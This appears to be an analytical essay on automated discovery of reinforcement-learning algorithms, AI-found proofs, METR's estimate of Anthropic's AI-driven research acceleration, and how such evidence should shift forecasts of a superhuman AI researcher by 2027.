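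It is also hard to tell which algorithm is better. Luo tested Disco103 on two tasks that never end. In one, a version of Catch in which the ball keeps bouncing, Disco103 scored 0.939 and DQN scored 0.769. In the other, which involves following a moving target, DQN scored higher by a similar margin. Anyone who had run only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

The published results fit the cautious reading better, but they don't rule out the optimistic one, which is a claim about a trend. So far, DiscoRL's evidence for that trend comes from very few searches. Testing update rules discovered in, for example, 50, 100, 200 and 400 environments on the same unfamiliar tasks against a tuned PPO would give much better evidence for either reading.

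### Discovery that a proof can settle

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found algorithms that settled long-open questions in theoretical computer science, but similar results may not follow in reinforcement learning.

One of these algorithms solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three terms, can all be true at once. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal version of its Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. Researchers had widely assumed that no such algorithm existed. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects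 a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified and simplified them.

A correct proof covers every possible input, and tuning the older algorithm can't overturn it. Checking a proof is also quick compared with finding one, especially if a computer does the checking, so an AI system can generate thousands of flawed attempts without losing much time to checking them.

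An update rule has no equivalent check. A computer could confirm in moments that a new drift function meets the two conditions of Kuba and colleagues, but that wouldn't show whether it works better than PPO's clipping. Goldie and colleagues make the same point about training agents to discover algorithms. They say that correctness is enough in mathematics, but that these agents need a measure of how good each algorithm is.

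That measure also requires more runs as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, detecting a 10% improvement takes 64 runs per algorithm, while detecting a 5% improvement takes 256 and a 2.5% improvement takes 1,024. A cleverer researcher might need to test fewer ideas, but would still need as many runs for each close comparison.

A proof about how running time grows doesn't establish that the new 3-SAT algorithm is faster than existing software on the formulas engineers need to solve. That has to be measured, as PPO's performance does. But some measurements are nearly as quick as checking a proof. MixFlow-MG, for example, computes the same meta-gradients as the standard method, so a programmer can compare the outputs and then measure the time and memory saved.

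*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task and compared one AI model with another rather than with unaided work. Still, it suggests that agents are likely to contribute soonest to faster code and lower memory use, where a test takes minutes. Better update rules should come later, because a reliable test of one can take hundreds of training runs.

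The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can have original algorithmic ideas, but much weaker evidence that laboratories can cheaply identify good ideas about training.

### How fast AI research is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the acceleration forecast. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

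The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate of this speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

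According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. So the speed-up so far seems to come from people working with AI rather than from AI inventing training methods by itself.

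Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger increase in the researchers' own speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that have the same effect as extra compute. The growth rates of the two therefore add up. If each normally supplies half of progress and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If compute normally supplies only a third, the factor is 2.5.
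2. Finding a compute multiplier takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, algorithms that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times as much labour.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is ten times.

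Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which fits. The last step also applies directly to PPO, because a search that finds the easy improvements to a drift function or a critic loss leaves harder ones for the next search.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute also produces discoveries. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

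labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its experiment compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would multiply it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50% once the added compute is counted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but experiment compute is a different quantity. The exponent on compute is probably higher than 0.45 for the search for update rules, because a language model can write a new loss function in seconds and the rest of the work is training agents.

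Until recently, Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

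These statements may be compatible. AI could help with most of the work on a model while progress stays on its old trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed. The situation could also have changed in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An index that a company tracks over time deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. If meta-learned rules were already speeding up a leading laboratory, the effect ought to show first at Google DeepMind, where DiscoRL was developed, but in October the company had found no speed-up.

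### What the forecasts rely on

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

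Their forecasts combine several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
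| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's main model, restricted to scenarios with a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

None of these methods takes a meta-learned update rule as an input, so the forecasts would be the same without LPO, OPEN or DiscoRL. The methods all concern general-purpose models that write code, run experiments and increasingly choose which ones to run. The same is true of August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which bases its model on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up for software engineers and AI companies' revenue.

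METR's assessment is harder to classify because the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Some of that progress could have come from automated searches over loss functions or optimizers, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Among attempts to replace PPO, the searches that use language models are closest to what these forecasters have in mind. RLDISCOVER and POISE have a general model propose changes to training code, which is part of what an AI researcher would do. Their mixed results against stronger baselines are therefore more relevant than anything that happened to DPO. But such results go out of date quickly, because the models that ranked below the standard implementations on DiscoBench were from 2025, and a forecast about 2027 depends on models one or two generations newer.

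### How much to update

Slow adoption of DPO should hardly change a forecast for 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that, by the end of that year, AI will do most of the work of designing training algorithms at some leading laboratory. The chance that practitioners would ignore DPO from 2022 to 2026 was perhaps 90% if this is going to happen and perhaps 95% if it isn't. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 90/95, and the forecast falls from 50% to about 49%.

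The two numbers are close because DPO has little in common with what the forecast covers. The search that led to DPO did not depend on how capable language models are, and DPO's adoption depended on convincing outsiders who had good reasons for doubt. A laboratory that asks its own agents for a better loss can test the result on a smaller version of its next training run. It can then adopt the change without waiting for a library update or outside approval, and might never announce it.

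The record should count for much more in a forecast about published meta-learned rules. LPG, VeLO, DPO, OPEN and DiscoRL are the best-known attempts, and none of them seems to have become the default in a major library. Laplace's rule, a standard rule of thumb for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gives the next such method a 1 in 7 chance (about 14%) of becoming a default, with no deadline. Something like 5% to 10% seems reasonable for the end of 2027. The chance that a loss function written by a language model becomes a default somewhere is considerably higher, since default loss functions change often and trying a new one takes little work.

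Forecasts should also discount headline gains. When a team reports that its search improved on its own baseline by 20%, a better guess is a single-digit percentage gain over a well-tuned program. However, only RLDISCOVER has measured this discount directly, and the discount should be smaller for a team that starts from strong code and tests with new seeds.

How far METR's assessment should move someone depends on which version of it they believe and what they expected beforehand. If AI's share of the acceleration is s, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + s × (overall speed-up − 1):

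| Overall speed-up | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, with all companies' models included | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 3, the high end of what would not surprise METR | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top row of the table roughly matches Greenblatt's forecast, but anyone who shared that forecast and accepts the middle row has a lot to revise.

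In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. To raise a 4% chance to 50%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one. That is a demanding standard for an estimate whose best evidence is secret. But METR saw that evidence, and Lifland and colleagues now think their earlier model was wrong, so 4% was probably too low a starting point. The February 2027 date in their table assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. A forecaster who thinks that figure may be too high would choose a later date.

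The same reasoning suggests a moderate change to forecasts of automated algorithm discovery. METR's findings and the 2026 proofs are reasons to raise them, and the weak results against strong baselines are a reason to lower them slightly. Training experiments could still be the bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The most useful figures a laboratory could publish are the share of its recent compute multipliers that AI proposed and how many of those held up when the laboratory tested them at full scale.
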